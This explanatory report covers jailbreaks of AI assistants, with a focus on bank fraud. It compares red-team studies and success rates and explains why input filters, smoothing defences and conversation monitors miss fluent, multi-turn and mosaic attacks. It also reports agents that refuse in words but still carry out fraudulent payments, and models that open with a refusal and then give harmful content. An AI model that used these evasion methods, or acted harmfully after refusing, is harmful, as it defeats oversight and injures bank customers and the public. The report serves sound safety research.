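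The six assistants failed more often, between 42% and 66% of the time, when the customer began with an honest, unrelated task. For example, one customer arranged for a registered person to collect an order, then asked for a gift card balance to be sent to a new email address. Reminding two of the assistants of the full policy just before the attack made no real difference. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the rise, since attacks of similar length without the honest task succeeded less often. Starting with three ordinary questions about a dispute may therefore help a bank customer's attack succeed as well as disguise it, though nobody has run this comparison for a bank.

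In Pai and Xian's simulated bank, the four assistants safely handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 fraud attempts. They did worst with money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts, and dealt properly with only five of 36 such attempts. These tests gave the assistants the relevant policy documents. When the best assistant had to find the documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51%, so part of the danger in a real bank may come from assistants failing to find the rule they should apply.

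Pai and Xian work for the software company LeanMCP and call these results preliminary. Each assistant had one try at each task, and the AI judge read only the conversation, so it could miss an unsafe action. But an assistant could also fail by passing a case to a human for the wrong reason, which might cost the bank nothing. The figures are better evidence of where assistants are weak than of how much money a bank would lose.

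An assistant with tools can also refuse in words but still carry out the harmful action. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulated more than 50 common business systems, including PayPal, and found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often acted first and refused afterwards, too late to prevent the harm. In tests of office work where the user was the attacker, the success rate for financial fraud ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 80% for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's toolkit. For GPT-5.2 in a different agent program, OpenClaw, the rate was only 40%. The software around a model can evidently matter a great deal, although each figure seems to rest on about ten cases.

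Chen and colleagues also describe why fraud is hard to block by restricting an agent's tools. In one case study, an agent made three fraudulent payments using the same steps it would have used for legitimate ones. The bank in the dispute example has the same problem, because its tool for filing disputes works the same way for true and false claims.

Other studies cover only advice. In *FinSafetyBench*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used court records, ethics exam questions and earlier test sets to write 1,881 requests for help with financial crime or misconduct. Five general-purpose open models almost never complied with the plain requests. With three kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate for English-language requests about crimes ranged from 32% to 94%, depending on the model. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the requests, since they kept only those that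 one of the five models consistently refused. All five models were also small by current standards, and none had a bank's system prompt.

Dimino and colleagues report even higher rates. Nine open models gave harmful financial answers to between 80% and 99.5% of requests within five rounds. But the system prompt cast the model as a former "black-hat" trader who explains financial crimes without moral judgment. That is close to a jailbreak in itself, and no bank would deploy such an assistant. The paper's more useful observation is that models were much worse at refusing financial misconduct when the request sounded legal or professional, as most of the questions in the dispute example do.

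### Who is responsible for the answers

Companies have had little success in blaming the chatbot. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which involved no jailbreak. A passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly replied that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

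The passenger won because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. Someone who had manipulated the chatbot into promising a discount would find it much harder to argue that their reliance was reasonable, so the decision would probably give them little help. A customer whose details the assistant had disclosed to a stranger would be in a stronger position because they had done nothing wrong. The tribunal considered neither situation, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

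US regulators have taken a similar position on banks. The CFPB's report says that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer finance laws as the processes they replace, and that companies may be liable when their chatbots don't. Leal adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, applies its existing safety and soundness expectations to generative AI and wants boards to oversee it. These duties are general and set no standard for how well an assistant must resist jailbreaks.

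In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee warned that a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It recommended AI-specific stress tests, according to Dimino and colleagues. Those tests would cover market shocks driven by AI, so a bank could pass them even if its assistant explained how to win a false dispute.

### Incidents and losses so far

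The best-known incidents with real customer assistants have mostly been embarrassing. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar, though no sale followed. In January 2024, a DPD customer who could not get help with a missing parcel persuaded the delivery company's chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising the company. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

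In August 2025, the news site Cybernews reported a more serious case involving Lena, Lenovo's support assistant. Cybernews researchers had got Lena to write an answer containing hidden code that could give an attacker a support worker's login session once the worker opened the conversation. The researchers did this as a demonstration, and Lenovo fixed the flaw. The case shows that a harmful answer can be used to attack the company's own staff, even if no customer believes it.

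Some evidence suggests that chatbot-written scams work on people. In 2025 Reuters, working with a Harvard researcher, got several leading public chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people, and sent a selection to 108 volunteers. About 11% clicked on a link. The chatbots were not customer assistants, and the test does not show how many people would have clicked on emails a scammer wrote without help.

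There is much less evidence of actual losses. Only Air Canada paid anything in these incidents, and the customer in that case had asked an honest question. Pai and Xian cite official US figures of roughly $16 billion to $18 billion in fraud losses for 2025, but say that AI agents did not cause them. Leal quotes a report that more than half of financial fraud now involves AI, but that figure includes deepfakes and false identities that criminals make with their own tools. TELUS Digital says that 86% of organisations have had a security incident related to AI, a category far broader than jailbroken assistants.

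The known losses are small, but others may go undetected. Leal found that many banks lack the logs to reconstruct what a chatbot told a customer. Suppose someone learns from the assistant which disputes the bank accepts without investigating, and files a false one a month later. It would look like any other dispute in the bank's records unless somebody connected it with the earlier conversation.

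## How easily are today's assistants jailbroken?

In four studies from 2026, attacks on leading models succeeded from 0.04% to 88% of the time. Some of this spread reflects differences between the models. The rest comes from the tests, because the success rate depends on who is attacking, what they ask for, what counts as one attempt and who decides whether an answer is harmful.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

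GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the test closest to what a real attacker would do. In spring 2026, investigators from the congressional audit office covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used generative AI services at the time. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned each service to one scenario.

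Every service produced a feasible plan, with a method and specific targets, in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In each case the service had responded to their prompts by refusing, removing material or suspending the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, which GAO has not made public. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), one service locked the account only after giving the information.

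ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the test once on each of four services and did not disclose which service produced which plan. The results therefore cannot rank the services, and one trial is too few to estimate a success rate for any of them. But if such sessions succeeded only 47% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of all four succeeding (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So a skilled tester with half a day probably succeeds about half the time or more, at least with services and scenarios like these.

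The companies accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products, but they disputed parts of the report. According to Raw Story, they objected that GAO had no control group, so nobody knows whether the investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. That objection concerns how much the answers would help an attacker and does not change the finding that the safeguards failed. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

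### The cost of a reusable method

For someone with many prohibited questions, a universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, would be more useful than hours of persuasion for a single plan. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how hard it is to find one. The team, led by the non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

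They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others, dropping it at either stage if it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

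| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search against Grok must therefore have cost about $3,700 in total. The figure for the other two models is a statistical bound, because 1,000 random tries found nothing but could have missed combinations that work. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Timm and colleagues use this kind of bound to estimate the minimum that an attacker searching this way would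 probably have to spend.

These prices depend heavily on the kind of attacker assumed. For cyberattacks alone, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5. The full paper has a second method, which allows for near-duplicates and assumes an attacker who tries combinations one by one and pays to confirm that a promising one is reliable. By that method the same jailbreak costs $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first test. The well-publicised gap of more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models also compares a simple average with a statistical bound. Applying the second method to both still gives a gap of at least about seventyfold in the four domains where Grok failed. In the fifth, biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

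Experience matters more than the choice of method. Against Grok, 77% of the combinations chosen by the red-teamer were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. An experienced attacker would therefore find a universal jailbreak for far less than these prices, while someone without FAR.AI's software might pay more. The announcement describes the dollar figures as a measure of difficulty, not a market price.

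The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that strong safeguards are possible. Timm and colleagues credit these results to more than a year of work on layered defences. But they left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, because running such a search across so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

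### Attackers who adapt

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate messages. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could change approach during a conversation, for example by rewording a refused request or escalating gradually. The 15 models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations.

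The success rate of single-message jailbreaks ranged from 2.19% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% against Amazon's Nova Micro. In conversations, it ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Many models that looked strong against single messages were much weaker in conversation. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 34% to 7.89% against Nova 2 Lite. A company that chose a model by its single-message score could easily pick the wrong one.

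A model's settings also affect how easily it can be jailbroken. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. A customer using an assistant built on that model could not tell which setting the deployer had chosen.

The 88% rate covers many kinds of content, so it should not be read as the chance of getting instructions for a bomb. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and the content that most often got through in the single-turn test was hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. FAR.AI's requests were all about weapons and cyberattacks, where providers have put most of their effort. The multi-turn test included serious subjects, but with few attempts on each. For example, attacks seeking bomb threats succeeded in two of 54 attempts (3.7%).

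An attacker who adapts need not be a person. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had an open model without refusals attack three versions of Claude. Franco heads the AI security lab at AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The campaign covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, hate speech and cybersecurity, and used several types of attack:

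- Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5.
- Persuasion, in which the attacking model reworded the request once without seeing a reply, succeeded 3.0% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1.
- Tree search, in which the attacking model tried several rewordings, read the replies and developed the most promising ones, succeeded 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% of the time against the same three models.

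A simpler search that revised its prompts step by step also worked better than persuasion on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though Franco completed only part of that campaign. Fixed disguises almost never worked in Franco's tests, which is consistent with FAR.AI finding hundreds of universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI combined several techniques in each prompt, and its successes were on Grok and Gemini, which Franco did not test.

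### Newer versions can be weaker

Franco pooled the results for persuasion and tree search, the only attack types used on all three models. Fable 5 gave a harmful answer 2.72% of the time, Opus 4.8 5.76%, and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, 8.19%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. But a better attacker should have helped with both attack types, and the gap between the two Fable versions was far larger for persuasion. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its exact size uncertain.

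The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attacks seeking help with psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those about white-collar crime. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, giving harmful answers to 26.7% of attacks, while both Fable versions were close to zero. A bank choosing a model should give more weight to the figure for white-collar crime than to the average. Fable 5.1 improved in one important area, child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

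Timm and colleagues found similarly mixed results in Grok. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer version had at least as many as before in the other four domains. The newest model in any of these studies is Fable 5.1, so they give no rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. It is not safe to assume that those models are harder to jailbreak because they are newer.

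### How the scoring changes the result

Franco had five models from different companies judge every answer that an initial scorer had flagged, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The judges differed widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. If one vote were enough, Opus 4.8 would have a jailbreak success rate of 10.39%, slightly worse than Fable 5.1's 9.91%. If all five votes were required, Fable 5.1 would be clearly weaker, at 4.11% compared with 1.37% for Opus 4.8. Only Fable 5 had the same rank under every voting rule, as the model most resistant to jailbreaks.

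The judges never saw answers that the first scorer had failed to flag, so Franco's rates are lower bounds. Timm and colleagues measured the equivalent error in their own scoring by having people label 600 answers. Their automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If those rates applied to every method, one that truly worked on 98% of requests would score only about 75%:

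0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75

Hundreds of combinations reached 75% anyway, so the judge probably misses fewer of the answers that strong methods produce. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published count. Missed answers do not seem to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. People found no jailbreaks in random samples of 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are slightly older models from the same companies.

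Judges also need to read each answer to the end. Franco examined a small sample of the answers that all five judges had flagged and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. Leal saw the same pattern in banking assistants.

A model can also score well by not answering. Fable 5 returned text in 56.1% of the pooled attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that returned text, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate against both, 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, so Fable 5's lower overall rate of successful attacks is a real advantage. But Franco's test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure whether honest users get empty replies as often, which would make the model less useful to them.

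Success rates from Franco and from Conley and Chang are not directly comparable because the two studies define an attempt differently. Franco counts a whole search as one attempt, and the step-by-step search could use up to 96 prompts (12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams). Conley and Chang count each attack within a conversation separately, with an average of 4.8 per conversation. Their multi-turn success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 11.16% per attack, but if the attacks were independent, about 43% of conversations would include at least one success.

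### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Target | Attack | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Four public chatbots with all their safeguards | A person, adapting over several hours | One feasible attack plan | Four out of four |
| Timm and colleagues | Hosted models with their providers' safeguards | 1,500 fixed combinations | One method that works on 75% of a domain's requests | None for two models, hundreds for two others |
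| Conley and Chang | 15 models without a finished product's filters | Single messages, then adaptive conversations | One successful attack | 2.19% to 64.91%, then 7.89% to 88.30% |
| Franco | Three Claude models without a finished product's filters | Fixed and adaptive attacks by another model | One harmful answer, confirmed by four of five judges | 0.04% to 8.8%, depending on model and attack |

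Claude Fable 5 appears in two of these studies, with no universal jailbreaks in one and 620 harmful answers in the other. Both results can be true because the studies counted different things. FAR.AI's table would not count a method that worked on half of a domain's requests, even though such a method would be a serious weakness. Franco counted even one harmful answer to one request, and the attacking model could rewrite its prompt to suit that request.

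Franco expects a finished product's system prompt, output filters and monitoring to reduce the success rates. GAO tested finished products and still got a plan from each, so these layers did not stop a patient person in spring 2026. They may still stop many less patient people, whom GAO's test did not include. A deployer would get the most relevant rate by running adaptive attacks against its own assistant on the subjects it cares about.

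### From one attempt to many

The earlier figures for repeated tries come from a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 2%, this gives 33% after 20 attempts and 87% after 100.

Real attempts are not independent, and the same average success rate can go with very different risks. Suppose that 2% of requests always get a harmful answer and the other 98% never do. The average is still 2%, but someone who repeats one request 100 times has a 2% chance of success, not the 87% they would have if attempts were independent. Most real cases fall between these two.

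In Franco's tree search against Fable 5, the easy requests succeeded in the first of three steps, and the rest were harder than average. The first step succeeded on 247 requests, about 3.2% of the total. At that rate, the two later steps would have added about 470 successes from the remaining requests. They added 230, for a total of 477, even though the attacking model could by then learn from the replies.

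Attempts also resemble one another. Ten working jailbreaks may be ten versions of one idea, which a single new filter could block together. Timm and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many distinct jailbreaks a collection is worth:

N = (Σ wᵤ)² / Σ Σ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ

Here wᵤ is the chance that combination u passes both the quick test and the full one. The overlap ρᵤᵥ is the share of techniques that combinations u and v have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), excluding techniques that every combination uses. The double sum in the denominator covers every pair, including each combination paired with itself. Ten equally good jailbreaks count as ten if they have no overlap, as one if they are identical, and as 100/55, or about 1.8, if every pair shares half of its techniques.

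Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. The much higher multi-turn rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that someone who learns from each refusal may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. An attacker can also reuse a successful method on the next request. However, the company may suspend the account before the hundredth attempt. The simple formula is therefore a useful warning about small percentages, but it does not predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

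### Is the information public anyway?

According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the services could turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Some people doubt that jailbreaks matter because anyone can look up the same information elsewhere. But a person working from public sources has to find the relevant facts, discard the wrong ones and fit the rest to a particular place and time. The services did much of this work for GAO's investigators.

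This answers the strongest version of the objection, that a jailbroken answer adds nothing if the information in it is public, but it doesn't establish how much the answer adds. Without a control group, the comparison with weeks or months is a judgement. To measure the difference, GAO would have needed people of similar skill to attempt the same task with only a search engine, and experts to grade all the plans without knowing which tools were used. If the search group had also finished within a day, the companies' objection would have been largely right.

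The saving probably varies with the user. GAO warns that generative AI helps less skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge, and those people would gain most from having the facts selected for them. They are also the least able to notice mistakes in the answer, whereas GAO had experts to check the plans. Earlier research found that jailbreaking could make a model's answers worse, and so less useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. They did not check the accuracy of the answers in their own tests, so their results do not establish how useful a jailbroken answer is.

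A similar objection is that an attacker can switch to another assistant when one refuses. FAR.AI's results support this, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken on many of the subjects where Claude and GPT were not. For public information, one provider's strong safeguards therefore protect the public only partly while a capable competitor remains easy to jailbreak. Neither objection applies to a bank's rules for approving disputes or to its customers' records, which an outsider cannot look up or get from a competitor's chatbot.

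## Why is checking the user's message not enough?

An input filter has to predict from the user's message whether the model's answer will be harmful. Most filters look for a visible trait, such as garbled text or a prohibited subject, and they work as long as attacks have that trait. But people can write jailbreaks in ordinary language, and a model will sometimes give a harmful answer to a message that contains no attack.

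### Four kinds of input filter

The simplest kind measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. For a message of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. The filter blocks messages above a threshold, on the assumption that attack text is improbable. That holds for the strings produced by GCG, a program that searches for a jumble of tokens to add to the end of a request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of these strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

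*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt in its test. The filter also passed every plain harmful request in the same dataset, because it detects unusual text rather than harm. An attacker who can calculate the filter's score can search for fluent strings instead. These strings almost always got past a filter that scored the whole prompt, but they did so less reliably when the filter scored short stretches separately. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the check needs no extra computation, since the model already calculates the probabilities used to measure perplexity. But code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so the filter would suit a bank's help desk better than a programming assistant.

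A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the assistant, that has learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Meta's Llama Guard is one, and Microsoft and Nvidia sell similar filters. A classifier can recognise both plain and disguised harmful requests, but it relies on new attacks resembling its training examples and on understanding any message the assistant can understand.

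A company can also use a second general-purpose model as a judge, with written instructions to rate whether a user is asking for something harmful. The company can change the rules by editing the instructions, without retraining the model. A large judge can follow a more complicated request than a small classifier can, but it costs more to run, and an attacker can include text meant to mislead it. The judge can only work if the purpose of the request is apparent from the text it is given.

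The last kind changes the message and takes a vote. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes N copies of the prompt, alters some characters at random in each, and has the model answer them all. Let Qⱼ be the j-th altered copy, and let JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) be 1 if a judge finds that the answer is a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Then

V = 1 if (1/N) Σ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise,

where γ is normally one half. The system returns one of the answers that agree with V. If most copies lead to refusals, the user gets a refusal. If most copies still work as jailbreaks, the user gets a harmful answer, even though the judge has just identified it as one. Researchers class the method as an input defence because its protection comes from altering the prompt.

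The method assumes that small changes break an attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG string often cut its success rate more than tenfold. If the changes break the attack in each copy with probability α, the vote stops it with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

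where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the vote stops the attack 99% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 0.2% of the time if α is 0.1. Voting therefore makes a fragile attack almost certain to fail and a sturdy one almost certain to succeed. It also requires ten answers instead of one. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) adds that altered characters make the model's ordinary answers worse, and replaces them with rewordings that keep the meaning.

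Input filters take little compute, except for voting methods and large judges. They act before the model writes anything, so when they block a prompt, the company doesn't pay to generate an answer and has no harmful text to withdraw. In an assistant with tools, they can stop a request before the model takes an action such as issuing a refund.

They also stop most known attacks that have a recognisable form. Without them, someone running an automated attack could repeat it thousands of times with little effort. In its developers' tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% by altering 10% of the characters in a prompt. Erase-and-Check deletes pieces from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. For harmful prompts with a short attack string at the end, it has a guaranteed accuracy of 92% or 99%, depending on the filter.

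### An audit of six defences

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested such defences against attacks written in fluent language. They took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. For each defence, they identified the assumption behind it. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what pattern should appear if that assumption was false.

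Five of the defences faced single-message attacks.

| Defence | Assumption | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a block of text at the end of the prompt | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Blanking out words and refilling them removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | 16.0% |
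| Perplexity filter | Attack text is improbable | 11.5% |

The perplexity filter failed most clearly. It detected nothing in 3,000 checks at five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed through it. The attacks were about as predictable as ordinary messages, or more so, so a threshold low enough to catch them would have blocked most honest users.

Erase-and-Check performed the same whether it deleted a tenth or half of the prompt, as the researchers had predicted. In a role-play prompt, the whole text sets up the scenario, so there is no separate attack at the end to remove. The two rewording methods have a different problem because they are designed to preserve the prompt's meaning, and here the meaning is the attack. Self-Denoised Smoothing blanks out 30% of the tokens and has the same model fill the gaps. The rest of a role-play prompt usually makes it obvious what is missing,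 so the model tends to rebuild the attack.

The averages can mislead because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so they had no room to improve. Only IBM's Granite 4.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 had complied with any, at rates of 56% and 24%. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's rate to 28%, a statistically significant improvement, but Phi-4's rose to 36%, which could be due to chance.

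Pratap and colleagues stress that defences can do harm. Their main example is SmoothLLM, which raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. They suggest that the altered characters disrupted the model's refusals but left the meaning of the attack intact. This is plausible, but some other rates rose when the defence was very unlikely to be the cause. Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter that never detected anything, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, which can block a prompt but cannot make a model more compliant. Random variation between runs or scoring errors probably explain those increases, and may explain part of Phi-4's. The test for Phi-4 gave a p-value of about 0.03, and among 30 comparisons one or two would reach that level by chance.

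The audit provides stronger evidence that these methods don't reliably stop fluent attacks than that they backfire. It did not test a trained classifier or a judge model as a stand-alone check on prompts, so it provides little evidence about the commercial filters many companies use. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defences, and would probably have succeeded more often if they had.

### Honest and dishonest users can send the same words

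An honest customer and a fraudster may both ask a bank why it turns disputes down. A filter that sees only the question has to treat them alike. For any given wording,

P(block | dishonest user) = P(block | honest user),

so a filter that stops 90% of the fraudsters who send it also stops 90% of the honest customers who do. A better classifier cannot change this, although information from outside the message, such as the account's history, might.

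Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, found that a judge model blocked most conspicuous attacks but passed many that read like ordinary requests. They also found that people disagreed about which everyday questions with a possible harmful use an assistant should answer. A general explanation would often be safe where a full answer would not, but the input filter has to decide before anyone knows which one the model will write.

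### Intent can build up over many messages

In gradual escalation, no single message needs to look harmful. The obvious remedy is a monitor that reads the whole conversation after each message and stops it when the evidence of harm becomes strong enough. This was the sixth defence in the audit. Pratap and colleagues used CUSUM, a standard statistical rule for noticing a change as early as possible. Let ℓᵢ be the evidence from the i-th message, positive if its score is more typical of an attack and negative if it is more typical of an honest conversation. The monitor calculates

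Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0,

and stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold h. Because G cannot fall below zero, an attacker can't build up credit with a long, harmless opening. The rule is provably close to the fastest possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that messages in an attack raise G on average. If each message is polite and looks ordinary, G stays near zero and the rule has nothing to react to.

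That is what happened in most of the 6,000 test conversations, each with four user messages. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42.1% of them. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack without a defence, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations here. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15.1% of those that didn't, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart. Pratap and colleagues count the alarms in the second group as false, but many of those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, for which an alarm would be right.

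The result may understate how well monitors work in general. This monitor's designers reported that it stopped 93% of attacks in their own test, but they had not specified how to add up the evidence, so the auditors chose the CUSUM rule. The individual messages in the original test also looked more suspicious.

A monitor that checks only one conversation at a time can't help if the user divides the task among several. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. A user might request the parts of a malicious program in separate chats, where each part has ordinary uses, and then put them together. They note that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in fiction, where several robots each perform a harmless-looking step in a poisoning. The user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, so someone who knows only the goal would first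 have to get a plan from somewhere. A company that keeps records by account could also connect the chats, unless the user spreads them over several accounts.

### The model may understand what the filter cannot

Disguising a request works best when the assistant can understand it and the filter can't. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests that GPT-4 could answer. A small filter in front of a powerful assistant is in much the same position as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that some gap of this kind between filter and assistant is unavoidable.

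Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. A message to an assistant can contain a program, such as instructions for decoding the rest of the message, so no filter can judge every such message correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length, but they argue that the difficulty persists in practice and point to the long struggle to detect malware.

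Their second result does apply to texts of limited length, but it concerns filters that read only the answer. Suppose that a user asks the model to encode its answer with a reversible code. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The model can apply any code that the user describes.
- An encoded harmful text counts as harmful if the recipient can decode it, and the filter doesn't know which codes the recipient knows.

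Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the set of texts that the filter permits. The theorem says that

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ,

which means that the filter has to block everything or allow everything. To see why, suppose it permits some texts and forbids others. Then some code turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. The filter cannot rule out that the user knows this code, so it would have to forbid the permitted text as well, which is a contradiction.

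This standard is very strict. A weather forecast would fail it, because a forecast could in principle be a coded recipe for a poison. Real filters only need to judge what is likely. Also, if a model makes mistakes when it applies a complicated code, the user gets a damaged answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt and answer together, which might see the user setting up the code. They also leave out methods that examine the model's internal activations.

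Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit for prompt filters specifically. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, since a company with a trustworthy filter as powerful as its model could use the filter as the assistant. They also assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The best-known one asks for

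f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, a solver has to perform t squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to reduce the exponent first. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the slow route takes five squarings to reach the answer, 4. If t is in the billions, the slow route takes billions of steps and the creator's shortcut is still quick.

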